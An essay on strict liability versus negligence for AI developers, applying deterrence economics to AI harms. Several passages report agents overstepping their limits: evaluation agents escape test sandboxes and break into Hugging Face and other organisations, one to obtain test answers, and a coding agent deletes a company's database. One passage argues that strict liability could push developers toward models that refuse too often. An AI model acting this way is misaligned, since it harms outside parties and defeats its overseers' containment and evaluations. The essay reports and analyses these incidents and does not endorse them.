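# Strict liability for AI developers: design, deterrence and its limits when a catastrophe cannot be undone

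## What strict liability is, and how it differs from negligence, product liability and fines

Strict liability is a legal rule that makes whoever causes a harm pay for it, whether or not they took reasonable care. Under negligence, the usual rule for accidents, a person pays only for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. Courts in England and the United States have long applied strict liability to people who keep wild animals or blast rock with dynamite. Some legal scholars now want to apply it to AI developers, the companies that train AI models and release them or use them internally.

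Suppose a developer builds an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions, and tests it as well as anyone in the industry knows how. The agent still breaks into the computer system of a company that has never dealt with the developer, and the repairs cost $2 million. Under negligence, the company bears that loss because the developer was not careless, whereas under strict liability the developer must pay for it anyway.

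Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws in an environment it considered highly isolated. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, used it to reach the internet, and inferred that Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, might hold the answers to the test. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems to get them. The models ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

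In the real case, unlike the imagined one, people disagree about how careful OpenAI was. It had left off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, because the test was meant to find the upper limit of their ability. In a multistate letter, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) complains that OpenAI never confirmed that the environment was isolated. The outcome of a negligence case could depend on how careful OpenAI was, but a court applying strict liability would not need to settle that question.

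### What the victim has to prove

Both rules belong to the law of torts. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured party can sue for money or a court order. In the United States tort law is mostly state law, and judges developed much of it case by case. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, lists what a plaintiff (the person suing) must ordinarily prove to win a negligence case:

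- Duty: the defendant owed the plaintiff some standard of conduct, usually reasonable care.
- Breach: the defendant fell short of it, for instance by acting carelessly.
- Damage: the plaintiff suffered an injury that the law recognises.
- Causation: the injury would not have occurred without the breach, and the link between them was direct enough. Typically this limits the defendant's responsibility to injuries that they could reasonably have anticipated.

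A hacked company's claim could fail on any of these. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts are less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic losses, such as lost revenue. A break-in may cause little other harm. OpenAI could deny breach by arguing that even the software's maker didn't know about the flaw its models used. Foreseeability is a smaller obstacle than it was before July 2026. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the news agency AFP that proving a developer could have anticipated such an incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen" (eNCA, *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, 2026).

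The test for breach is also narrow. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of a driver who runs someone over in an SUV. A court would consider whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to everyone else on the road. Weil expects courts to check, in the same way, whether an AI developer ran the standard tests and installed the standard safeguards, but probably not to examine the decision to train and deploy a powerful model that nobody fully understands.

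Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove breach. The classic English case is *Rylands v Fletcher*, decided by the House of Lords in 1868. Rylands had hired contractors to build a reservoir on his land. They did the work badly, the reservoir burst, and the water flooded a neighbouring mine that Fletcher ran, causing £937 of damage. Rylands had to pay even though the contractors were the ones who had been careless. In 1890 another English court applied a similar rule to a company whose elephant had attacked someone at its amusement park, holding that a person who keeps a wild animal does so at their own peril. On the same reasoning, a developer whose agent escaped through a flaw in someone else's software would not avoid liability by blaming the flaw.

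Strict liability leaves the other elements of a claim in place, so it does not make a developer pay for every harm. The victim must still show that this defendant caused this harm, which may be the hardest part when AI agents are involved. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and went to the FBI without knowing who was behind it, and according to *The Agents are Escaping*, it took ten days to learn that the agents were OpenAI's. If OpenAI had kept quiet, or if the agents had been running on a freely downloadable model on a rented server, the victim might have had no one to sue.

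Strict liability also applies only to harm from the danger that justified the rule. A tiger's owner is strictly liable if the tiger bites a visitor, but a visitor who trips over its water bowl must prove negligence. Similarly, strict liability for advanced AI would cover an AI agent breaking into a computer system, but not a collision with the developer's delivery van.

Strict liability also leaves the defendant some defences. PastPaperHero's guide to the US bar exam lists assumption of risk, where the victim knowingly accepted the danger, and the victim's own negligence, which can reduce or defeat a claim depending on the state. The judges in *Rylands* left open a possible exception for escapes caused by an overwhelming natural event.

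Since January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". A nonprofit is now using this provision against OpenAI, as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports. The statute does not impose strict liability, because a plaintiff who sues in negligence still has to prove carelessness.

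### Three rules that share the name

"Strict liability for AI" can mean any of three rules, each of which places liability on a different defendant and has its own conditions.

The rule that applies to dynamite is strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. The legal publisher LexisNexis describes such an activity as one that is uncommon in its setting, threatens foreseeable and significant harm, and stays highly risky even when people take reasonable care. If blasting throws rubble through a neighbour's window, the person doing the blasting pays, even if the dynamite worked exactly as its manufacturer intended. Weil wants courts to extend this rule to the development of frontier AI systems, the most capable ones of their day, though it is doubtful that courts would agree.

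Product liability makes a seller or maker pay for harm caused by a defective product. The plaintiff must prove that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury, but need not prove that the seller was careless. The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) describes the field as covering injury to "a buyer or third party". Much therefore depends on whether the product was defective, and a defective design is hard enough to distinguish from a careless one that lawyers plead both. The complaint in Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026) alleges a design defect and a failure to warn under strict product liability, and then alleges both again under negligence.

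Product liability would be hard to apply to the July break-in, because a product liability claim begins with a sale and OpenAI was running the models for its own purposes. One of them was a research prototype that it never intended to release. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ketan Ramakrishnan counts a developer's internal use of its models among the situations that product liability does not readily cover. Some of the most capable and least tested systems are in internal use.

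Employers also face a form of strict liability, called vicarious liability. If a delivery driver negligently hits a cyclist on the job, the employer may have to pay, however carefully it chose and trained the driver. Vicarious liability applies only if the employee committed a tort, and ordinarily only if they did so as part of the job. Weil argued after the incident that OpenAI would have been liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* reports his view that vicarious liability doesn't cover an AI model, because a model is neither a person nor an employee. The odd result is that a company may shed this liability by handing a task from a person to a machine.

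Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale, compares all three rules with negligence and favors negligence, with qualifications. He considers it flexible enough for a technology with so many uses and thinks it better accounts for AI's benefits to people other than the developer.

### Who receives the money, and when

A company that loses a case or breaks a rule may have to make several kinds of payment. News reports often do not distinguish between these payments, which deter in quite different ways.

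| Payment | Who receives it | What triggers it | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages | The victim | A tort that caused harm | After the harm |
| Punitive damages | The victim, on top of compensation | A tort plus especially bad conduct | After the harm |
| Regulatory fine | The state | A broken rule, with or without harm | After the violation, possibly before any harm |
| Criminal penalty | The state, if the penalty is money | A crime, usually one that requires a guilty state of mind | After conviction |

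Compensatory damages cover the victim's loss. In a Congressional Research Service example, a defendant who negligently causes $3,000 of property damage may owe the owner $3,000. Victims can also recover for pain and suffering, which is harder to value in money. Courts add punitive damages, which are meant to punish or deter, only in exceptional cases, and both the US Constitution and state statutes can limit the amount. Strict liability by itself changes only whether the defendant owes compensation. A developer that had taken every reasonable precaution would seldom owe punitive damages under the present rules. This matters when the harm a company risked is far greater than the harm it caused.

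Regulators can impose a fine without showing that anyone was hurt. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, they can fine a company for failing to label AI-generated content, as Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* points out. The company must, however, have broken a rule that was written in advance. Strict liability does not require any official to know beforehand which precaution the developer should have taken, but the developer owes nothing until someone gets hurt.

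Criminal law is the least suited of the four to an accident with an autonomous agent. The main US computer crime statute requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face, according to Mondaq. Calo told AFP that a prosecutor would have to show at least recklessness, which he described as going ahead despite being substantially certain that the crime would occur.

Damages also normally depend on a victim who is willing to sue. Hugging Face's chief executive said in the summer that his company would not sue for the time being. He instead asked OpenAI to publish the records of what its agents had done and to commit $100 million, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* (2026). The nonprofit sued in September. In November, California's attorney general filed a suit accusing OpenAI of obstructing investigations and lacking proper safeguards,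 as CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports.

### Developers, deployers, users and strangers

OpenAI trained the models, deployed them and set their task, so there was only one company to blame. Usually more parties are involved. The developer's model may reach the public through a deployer, the business or person that uses it in a product, service or task. A user may then give it instructions, and a cloud company may host it for all of them. The victim may be a third party who had no part in any of these dealings.

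In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental businesses. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic had developed the model and Cursor had built the coding tool around it. PocketOS, which suffered the damage, had itself chosen to run the agent. Axios recounts an Australian case in which a man sent an agent to find him a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly broke into the booking software and took a place from someone who had reserved it and had no part in the decision to use the agent.

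A single event can harm both a user of a product and someone who is not a user. After a Connecticut man who used ChatGPT killed his mother and himself, her estate sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot had validated his paranoid delusions about her, as Fortune (2025) reported. His estate has also sued and wants punitive damages, according to the law firm Hagens Berman.

Economists would call the mother's death, if the allegations are right, an externality, meaning a harm that an activity imposes on people who have no say in it and aren't compensated. A customer who dislikes the risk of an AI product can refuse to buy it, or demand a lower price or a better contract, but a stranger can't do any of these. OpenAI learned something valuable from its July test, for example, while Hugging Face had to clean up an intrusion. This is why Weil, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*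 summarises his position, concentrates on third parties and worries less about how AI companies treat their own customers. Strict liability would make the company that created the risk pay for the stranger's losses.

How much good that would do depends on whether the threat of having to pay makes developers safer or mostly moves money around after the damage is done. It also depends on whether the threat still works when the harm is a global catastrophe. Weil himself concedes that damages for a million deaths would bankrupt the company responsible, and that after human extinction nobody would be left to sue.

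## Why having to pay should make a developer more careful

The claim that liability prevents accidents comes from economics. A company that must pay for the accidents it causes will treat them as a cost of doing business, and will prevent them whenever prevention costs less than paying for them. Steven Shavell (1980) worked out how far strict liability and negligence each have this effect in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*.

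### Care level and activity level

Suppose a developer spends x on testing a model before launch, the chance of an accident is p(x), and an accident would do harm H. More testing makes an accident less likely, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The expected harm, or average loss over many similar projects, is p(x)H. Society bears both the cost of testing and the harm, so the best amount of testing minimizes x + p(x)H. Shavell's survey of the field, *Liability for Accidents* (2005), starts from this formula.

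In the following example an accident would do $1 billion of harm, and courts treat $5 million of testing as reasonable care.

| Spending on testing | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Developer's expected cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
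| $5 million | 1% | $10 million | $15 million | $15 million | $5 million |
| $12 million | 0.8% | $8 million | $20 million | $20 million | $12 million |

The best choice is to spend $5 million on testing. That cuts the expected harm by $10 million, while spending another $7 million would cut it by only $2 million more.

Both rules lead the developer to run the tests. Under strict liability it pays for the testing and for any accident, so its costs are the same as society's. Under negligence it owes nothing for an accident once it has spent the $5 million on testing, but if it skips the tests, it can expect to pay $20 million. The economist John Prather Brown showed in 1973 that either rule can produce the right level of care.

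Shavell added the activity level, which is how much of a risky activity a company does, rather than how carefully it does it. Suppose the project would earn $12 million before the costs of testing and accidents. The best amount of testing costs $5 million and still leaves $10 million of expected harm, so going ahead would make society $3 million worse off. Under strict liability the developer would have to pay for both, so it drops the project. Under negligence it pays only for the testing, so it expects to keep $7 million and launches, leaving other people to bear the remaining risk.

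The same reasoning applies to how many models a company trains or how many agents it runs at once. Each unit of activity costs society x + p(x)H. Under strict liability the developer pays all of that, so it stops expanding when another unit would earn less than that amount. Under negligence a careful developer pays only x, so it expands further. The difference is p(x)H, so negligence works worst for activities that remain very dangerous even when done carefully.

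Courts could in principle treat doing too much of an activity as carelessness. Shavell thinks they avoid this because they would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive, or how much an industry ought to produce. Ramakrishnan doubts that this reluctance would protect an AI developer. He thinks releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can equally count as a lack of care, and courts already judge such decisions. In 2014, for example, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

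Ramakrishnan is probably right about flagrant cases, but the $12 million project is less clear. To call that launch negligent, a court would have to know what the project was worth and that the remaining risk was 1%. If the risk was 0.5%, the total cost would be $10 million and the launch would be justified. Under strict liability, the court only has to measure the harm, and the developer, which knows more about its own project, weighs the project's value against its total cost.

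Victims can also affect the risk, for example by leaving their servers unpatched. Strict liability with a defence for the victim's own negligence gives both sides a reason to be careful, but it gives careful victims no reason to do less of whatever exposes them to harm. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on losses and levels of care can lead both sides to the best levels of care and activity. Strict liability is the better choice when limiting the injurer's activity matters more than limiting the victim's. He thinks this helps to explain why the law applies strict liability to explosives and wild animals, where the injurer is doing something unusual and the victims are leading ordinary lives. A company whose website is hacked by someone else's AI agent seems to fit that pattern.

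### Safety research

Activity level is a problem under negligence only because courts leave it out of the standard of care. Developers will likewise neglect anything else that courts leave out, such as research into safety technology, which is Shavell's example.

Suppose $2 million of research would produce a new test that cuts the risk in the example from 1% to 0.4%. Under strict liability, the developer's expected costs would fall from $15 million to $11 million, and the $12 million project would become worth launching. Under negligence, the developer already avoids liability by spending $5 million on ordinary testing. The research would cost it another $2 million and save it nothing, because no court would call a company careless for failing to use a test that nobody had invented.

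This matters for AI because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, treats this incentive as an advantage unique to strict liability. He was replying to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), who also think, in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, that strict liability gives an especially clear incentive to do more than regulations require. But they think negligence can have a similar effect, because courts treat a failure to follow industry standards as evidence of carelessness. However, that mainly pushes a company to match what its competitors already do.

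Even strict liability would not fully reward safety research. If a developer publishes a better test, its competitors have fewer accidents too, but the developer saves only the damages it would have paid itself. Weil accepts this and suggests prizes, subsidies and government funding for such research.

### Customers and strangers

Liability matters less when the people at risk can protect themselves by choosing what to buy. Shavell assumes that customers consider a product's full price, which is its market price plus the accident losses they expect to bear themselves. If diners knew the risk of food poisoning at every restaurant, a dirty restaurant would lose customers to clean ones that charged the same, so it would have a reason to clean its kitchen even if nobody could sue.

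Customers rarely know how risky each restaurant is. If they know only the average risk, a restaurant that cleans its kitchen can't charge more for doing so, and without liability none of them will bother. Either liability rule solves that problem. If customers also underestimate the average risk, they will eat out too often. Only strict liability corrects this, because it adds the cost of the food poisoning that still happens to the price of a meal.

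AI customers vary in the same way. A business that buys a coding agent can test it first, read about accidents like the one at PocketOS, and switch to another supplier. Someone who asks a chatbot about medicine probably has little idea whether that chatbot makes more mistakes than its competitors.

Shavell uses taxis as an example of harm to strangers. Passengers compare fares, not the danger to pedestrians, and under negligence a careful driver doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen, so fares are too low and people take too many rides. An AI agent's customers likewise have little reason to pay extra for one that is less likely to break into somebody else's computers. If the developer had to pay for such break-ins, a safer agent would cost less to offer. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* describes advocates of liability as hoping for a "race to the top" in safety,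 by which they mean roughly this effect.

Customers may still avoid a company that is notorious for harming other people. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that the damage a lawsuit does to a company's reputation deters it more than the money it has to pay. That could favour a negligence rule over strict liability, because a plaintiff who has to prove carelessness has more reason to look for internal warnings and ignored advice. He doesn't find this decisive, since plaintiffs who want punitive damages will look for the same evidence under strict liability. Several of the families suing OpenAI over deaths linked to ChatGPT already allege that the company cut its safety testing short to release a model sooner.

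### When the threat of paying works

The example assumed that a developer under strict liability would certainly pay for exactly the harm it caused. In practice, the deterrence argument needs five things to be true:

- The company expects its victims to sue.
- The victims can prove that its model caused the harm.
- Courts measure the harm correctly.
- The company can afford to pay.
- Its leaders respond to expected costs.

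The fourth is false for the largest accidents, because a company cannot lose more than it has. The other four can be false even when the harm is small.

Victims sue only if they expect to recover more than the case will cost them. Shavell gives the example of a victim who has lost 100 but would have to spend 200 on a lawsuit. The victim doesn't sue, even though the threat of a suit would have persuaded the injurer to spend 1 on a precaution that prevents 99 out of 100 accidents. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that lawsuits are also harder when the harm is spread over many victims or several jurisdictions. Someone whose bank password was stolen with an AI system's help may never learn that AI was involved. Hugging Face held off suing even after it learned who was responsible.

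If victims recover their losses in only one case out of four, the $5 million of testing in the example saves a strictly liable developer $2.5 million in expected damages, so the developer skips it. Testing saves the developer more than it costs only if the chance of having to pay is above one half. The usual remedy in economic theory is to multiply the damages, so if injurers pay in one case out of four, courts should award four times the harm. Shavell recommends this for harms that are easy to hide or that victims often leave unclaimed, but not for harms that everyone notices.

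Negligence can preserve the incentive to test at a lower chance of having to pay than strict liability can. A developer that spends $5 million on tests avoids all $20 million of expected damages, so testing is worthwhile as long as the chance of having to pay is above one quarter. This holds only if a court would make a developer that skipped the tests pay for the entire accident.

Under negligence law, a careless developer might not have to pay, because the plaintiff must prove that the carelessness caused the injury. Suppose testing halves the risk of an accident. Half of the accidents at developers that skip testing would then have happened anyway. Courts traditionally require proof that the carelessness more likely than not caused the injury. A plaintiff with only these figures could show a 50% chance, which falls just short, and the developer would pay nothing. Under strict liability,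 the plaintiff needs to show only that the model caused the harm.

Even that connection can be hard to prove when a developer, a company that modified the model, an internet provider and a user all played a part. Ramakrishnan adds that this difficulty could lead developers to make riskier choices. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep records that may later show who used it in a cyberattack. If it lets anyone download the model instead, misuse becomes easier and victims have less evidence. Under negligence, the developer has to consider that a court might find the release careless, and Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability has no equivalent check. That seems a little too strong, because a riskier release would also lead to more accidents, and victims could trace some of them to the developer.

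When the cause of a loss is uncertain, courts could use proportional liability. If there is a 30% chance that a developer's model caused a $10 million loss, the developer would pay $3 million. Shavell shows that this preserves the right incentives as long as the court can estimate the probability. For an anonymous attack carried out with one of several downloadable models, the estimate might be little more than a guess.

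Courts don't have to measure harm correctly in every case. A developer chooses its precautions before it knows who will be hurt or how badly, so damages only need to be right on average. They won't be if courts consistently err in one direction. Courts sometimes leave out losses that are hard to estimate, such as the profits a shop loses after a fire, and Shavell suggests that a rough estimate may be better. Some harms from AI are much harder to price. Van der Merwe and colleagues mention election interference and damage to the information people rely on, neither of which translates easily into an injury or a repair bill. If courts counted less than half of the harm in the example, a strictly liable developer would again skip the $5 million of testing. If they counted too much, it would test more than is worthwhile or abandon useful projects.

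The last premise is that a company's leaders judge the risks correctly. Suppose they think that every risk in the example is a fifth of its true size. They then expect an untested launch to cost $4 million in damages and testing to save them only $2 million, so they launch without testing. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry about a "winner's curse", in which the companies that release models most eagerly are the ones that think their own models safest, whether or not they are right. This is a serious weakness for AI because there are few past accidents that could correct an optimist. Ramakrishnan thinks that sophisticated companies respond to financial incentives fairly well when the stakes are enormous, but that doesn't help if they underestimate the risk.

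Weil proposes making developers buy liability insurance, with more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. The insurer would estimate the risk itself, and the developer would start paying for it at deployment instead of years later, after a trial. This works only if insurers judge the risk better than developers do. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that insurers may find some of these risks too difficult, or even impossible, to insure.

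Leaders might also avoid learning about dangers, because under negligence an internal report describing one can later help a plaintiff show that the company was careless. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that strict liability for certain risks could reduce this problem. In his later article, Ramakrishnan calls that a partial solution at most. The report could still expose the company to punitive damages, and it could help victims prove causation, which becomes more valuable to them once they no longer have to prove fault. On the other hand, a company that will have to pay whether or not it was careless gains more from finding a defect before it does any damage.

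### Objections to strict liability

The most common objection is that strict liability would hold back useful innovation. AI can benefit people who never pay the developer, and van der Merwe and colleagues fear that developers would give up activities that do the public more good than harm. Suppose the $12 million project would also bring $8 million of benefits to medical researchers who use its results for free. It would then be worth $20 million and cost $15 million, so it should go ahead. A strictly liable developer would still compare its own $12 million with the $15 million cost and drop the project, though it would launch under negligence.

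Weil replies that governments should pay for such benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, instead of letting developers leave some of the harm to others. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) also favours combining strict liability with subsidies. With an $8 million grant, the developer would expect a profit of $5 million and would keep its full incentive to test. Negligence is a much cruder subsidy because it relieves the developer of $10 million in expected damages whether the project brings the public $8 million of benefits or none.

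Ramakrishnan doubts that subsidies could be precise enough. Suppose someone asks a chatbot what dose of a common medicine is unsafe. Most people who ask want to avoid harm, but a few may want to hurt themselves. A strictly liable developer would earn little from a helpful answer but have to pay when someone misused one, so it would probably train the model to refuse too often. A general grant would not change that, because the developer would receive it however the model answered. The government would have to subsidise particular kinds of useful answer, which would take a great deal of expertise.

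This is a good argument against making developers strictly liable for everything people do with their models. It applies much less to harm a model causes by its own misconduct. For example, the public would have lost nothing if OpenAI's models had refused to break into Hugging Face.

Strict liability might also favour rich incumbents. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) disputes the view of Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law that a patchwork of state liability rules would stifle innovation and disadvantage smaller developers. One reply is that liability depends on risk, so a small company whose model can do little damage would owe little, but this doesn't help a small company with a dangerous model. A large developer may be able to set aside $1 billion, while a start-up has to buy insurance. Under Weil's insurance plan, a developer that could neither afford cover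 nor raise enough capital could not deploy its model. Shavell notes that such asset requirements can exclude firms whose work would have been worth the risk. Without these requirements, start-ups may have the advantage because they have less to lose.

Some critics of strict liability who worry about catastrophic AI would rather make negligence more demanding. They think it unfair to make a developer pay when it did everything it could, because nobody can guarantee how a model will behave. They would impose very high duties of care and make the developer prove that it had met them, as in some claims against airlines. They also point out that courts have handled other technical subjects, such as the design of chainsaws.

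Making the developer prove its care would help victims who cannot see inside the company. But it would give a developer that can prove its care no reason to drop the $12 million project or pay for the $2 million of research. As for fairness, someone has to bear the loss, and a stranger who was harmed had even less control over the model than its developer did.

In Shavell's model, the best legal standard is usually somewhat stricter than the level of care that would otherwise be ideal, because a negligence rule does not limit activity directly. But a standard can easily be too strict. If courts required $12 million of testing in the example, developers would comply, since ignoring the standard would cost them at least $15 million. They would spend an extra $7 million to prevent $2 million of harm.

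It is also unclear whether strict liability or negligence would be cheaper to run. Shavell expects strict liability to produce more lawsuits, but simpler ones that are easier to settle. The difference could matter because, by several estimates, legal and other costs across the liability system as a whole come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

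## What present law would do with harm caused by AI

Negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States, according to Ramakrishnan. State courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, and strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities would cover AI only if judges extended it. The table gives the likely strength of a claim against the developer in four cases.

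| Case | Negligence | Product liability | Abnormally dangerous activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot contributes to a user's death | Fairly strong, though causation is disputed | Strong if the court treats the chatbot as a product | Very weak |
| An agent breaks into an outside company during internal testing | Strong on carelessness, weak on financial loss | Fails, because nobody sold anything | Arguable, but a hack may cause no physical harm |
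| Thieves steal a model's weights and use them in an attack | Depends on how good the security was | Fails, because the developer didn't supply the model | Arguable if people are hurt |
| A criminal alters a freely released model | Uncertain | Weak | Weak |

### The test for an abnormally dangerous activity

American judges often follow the Restatements, summaries of the common law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* gives a judge six factors to weigh:

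- The activity carries a high risk of harm to people, land or belongings.
- The harm is likely to be great.
- Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk.
- The activity is not in common use.
- The activity is unsuited to the place where it happens.
- Its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

The *Restatement (Third)* replaces the older test's factors with two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. The new test no longer considers the activity's value, a factor that lets a developer argue under the older test that AI is too valuable to treat like dynamite.

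In deciding whether to impose strict liability, courts give weight to whether reasonable care would have prevented the harm. In 1990 a federal appeals court refused to hold a chemical's maker strictly liable for a toxic leak from a rail car near Chicago that cost nearly $1 million. The court reasoned that careful maintenance of the car would have prevented the leak, so negligence law could deal with it.

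### A chatbot linked to a user's death

In 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, and in May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead. As UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains, the judge held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about ideas or expression within it.

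The distinction comes from older cases about books. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on a published guide, because the guide's contents were ideas. A missing age check in a chatbot app is easy to call a design defect, but a sentence that encourages a child to die is harder to classify because it is both expression and a result of how the company trained the model. At an early stage of *Garcia*, the judge was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

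Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle *Garcia* and four related cases. As a result, no appeals court has reviewed the ruling, and other judges are free to disagree with it. A Senate bill introduced in 2025 would classify AI systems as products.

Even if a chatbot counts as a product, the family must prove that it was defective. Depending on the state, they would have to show that a safer design was feasible, or that the chatbot was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Either is easier to show if the chatbot urged a child to die than if it missed a subtle sign of distress. In a negligence claim, the family must prove that the company was careless, which usually means obtaining its internal records. Ramakrishnan proposes letting a jury infer carelessness from the model's behaviour alone in flagrant cases. Anat Lior, a law professor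 at Drexel University, similarly told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault without examining the car's data.

The developer's best defence is often that it did not legally cause the harm. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that broke the causal link between an earlier wrong and the death, though they make exceptions, such as when the defendant had a special duty to protect the person. A developer can raise a similar defence when a user kills someone else. However, the defence is weak if the suicide or crime is what the defendant should have guarded against. A company that has records of users in crisis would struggle to argue that the outcome was unforeseeable.

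Negligence law may not help if a chatbot causes distress but no physical injury, because it ordinarily imposes a duty to avoid emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a child who might have no claim after a carelessly designed model talks to them in a highly sexualised way.

Courts almost certainly would not apply strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to harm caused by AI, because talking to a chatbot is a common activity and better safeguards can remove much of the risk.

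The suits against OpenAI may eventually produce the appellate rulings that *Garcia* did not. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued in August 2025, and seven more suits followed on one day that November. By August 2026, Axios had counted a dozen that blamed ChatGPT for deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance. OpenAI still faced several of them in mid-November (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

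State governments have sued too. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. It is seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). By late October, eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety, particularly for children, according to Neely's *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (2026). Such a claim depends on what the company told its customers, so it avoids the question of whether ChatGPT is a product.

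### An agent that breaks into another company

In the July break-in, the agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers. They also obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform, and got into an application run by a customer of Modal, another cloud company, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Nine days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, beginning in April. In the most serious case, the models reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a security company lost credentials. When Anthropic published its account, it had made contact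 with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

A victim suing for negligence would have strong evidence of carelessness. OpenAI and Anthropic both believed that their tests were isolated, and both had left off safeguards that they use on public models. But in late May, one OpenAI team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. Anthropic concedes that checking every internet connection beforehand and monitoring the tests live would have helped expose the problem sooner. It attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment, so a victim might sue Irregular too.

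Damage is the harder element to establish, because courts are reluctant to compensate purely economic loss. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, for example, California's supreme court held in 2019 that local businesses could not recover lost income, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. Hugging Face has a better case than those businesses, since the agents entered its own systems. But copying data doesn't necessarily damage anything, and much of the company's loss may be the cost of investigating and cleaning up.

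If a person had broken in, the victim could sue that person for an intentional tort, but an AI model cannot be sued. Ramakrishnan calls gaps like this a "remedial black hole". He wants courts to recognise a duty to take care not to release agents whose acts would be intentional torts or crimes if a person committed them. This duty would help Hugging Face only if it covered internal tests as well as public releases.

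The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US computer crime statute, also lets victims sue for financial losses. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, argue that a company could be reckless if it disables a capable model's safeguards and leaves it connected to outside networks. They cite a 1991 appeal in which the court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-replicating program spread through university, government and military computers without further instructions from him.

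That theory is vulnerable because the provision it relies on requires intentional access to someone else's computer, and recklessness is enough only for the damage that follows. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic meant to keep their models inside a test. No court has decided whose intent counts when an AI system does the hacking. The statute also bars civil claims for negligent software design, and OpenAI would probably argue that a suit over its safeguards is such a claim.

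Product liability fails because these tests involved no sale. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities seems to fit better, because few companies run hacking tests with highly capable models and no safeguards, and the people at risk have nothing to do with the tests. But the *Restatement (Third)* requires a risk of physical harm, and stolen data may not qualify. The evidence of carelessness also weakens the claim, because if ordinary checks would have kept the models contained, the activity was not highly dangerous even with reasonable care.

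UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) raises the possibility of applying the English rule in *Rylands v Fletcher*, and the question of whether this type of harm was foreseeable. Since 1868 the courts have limited that rule to protecting interests in land, so a company whose rented servers were hacked would probably need another claim.

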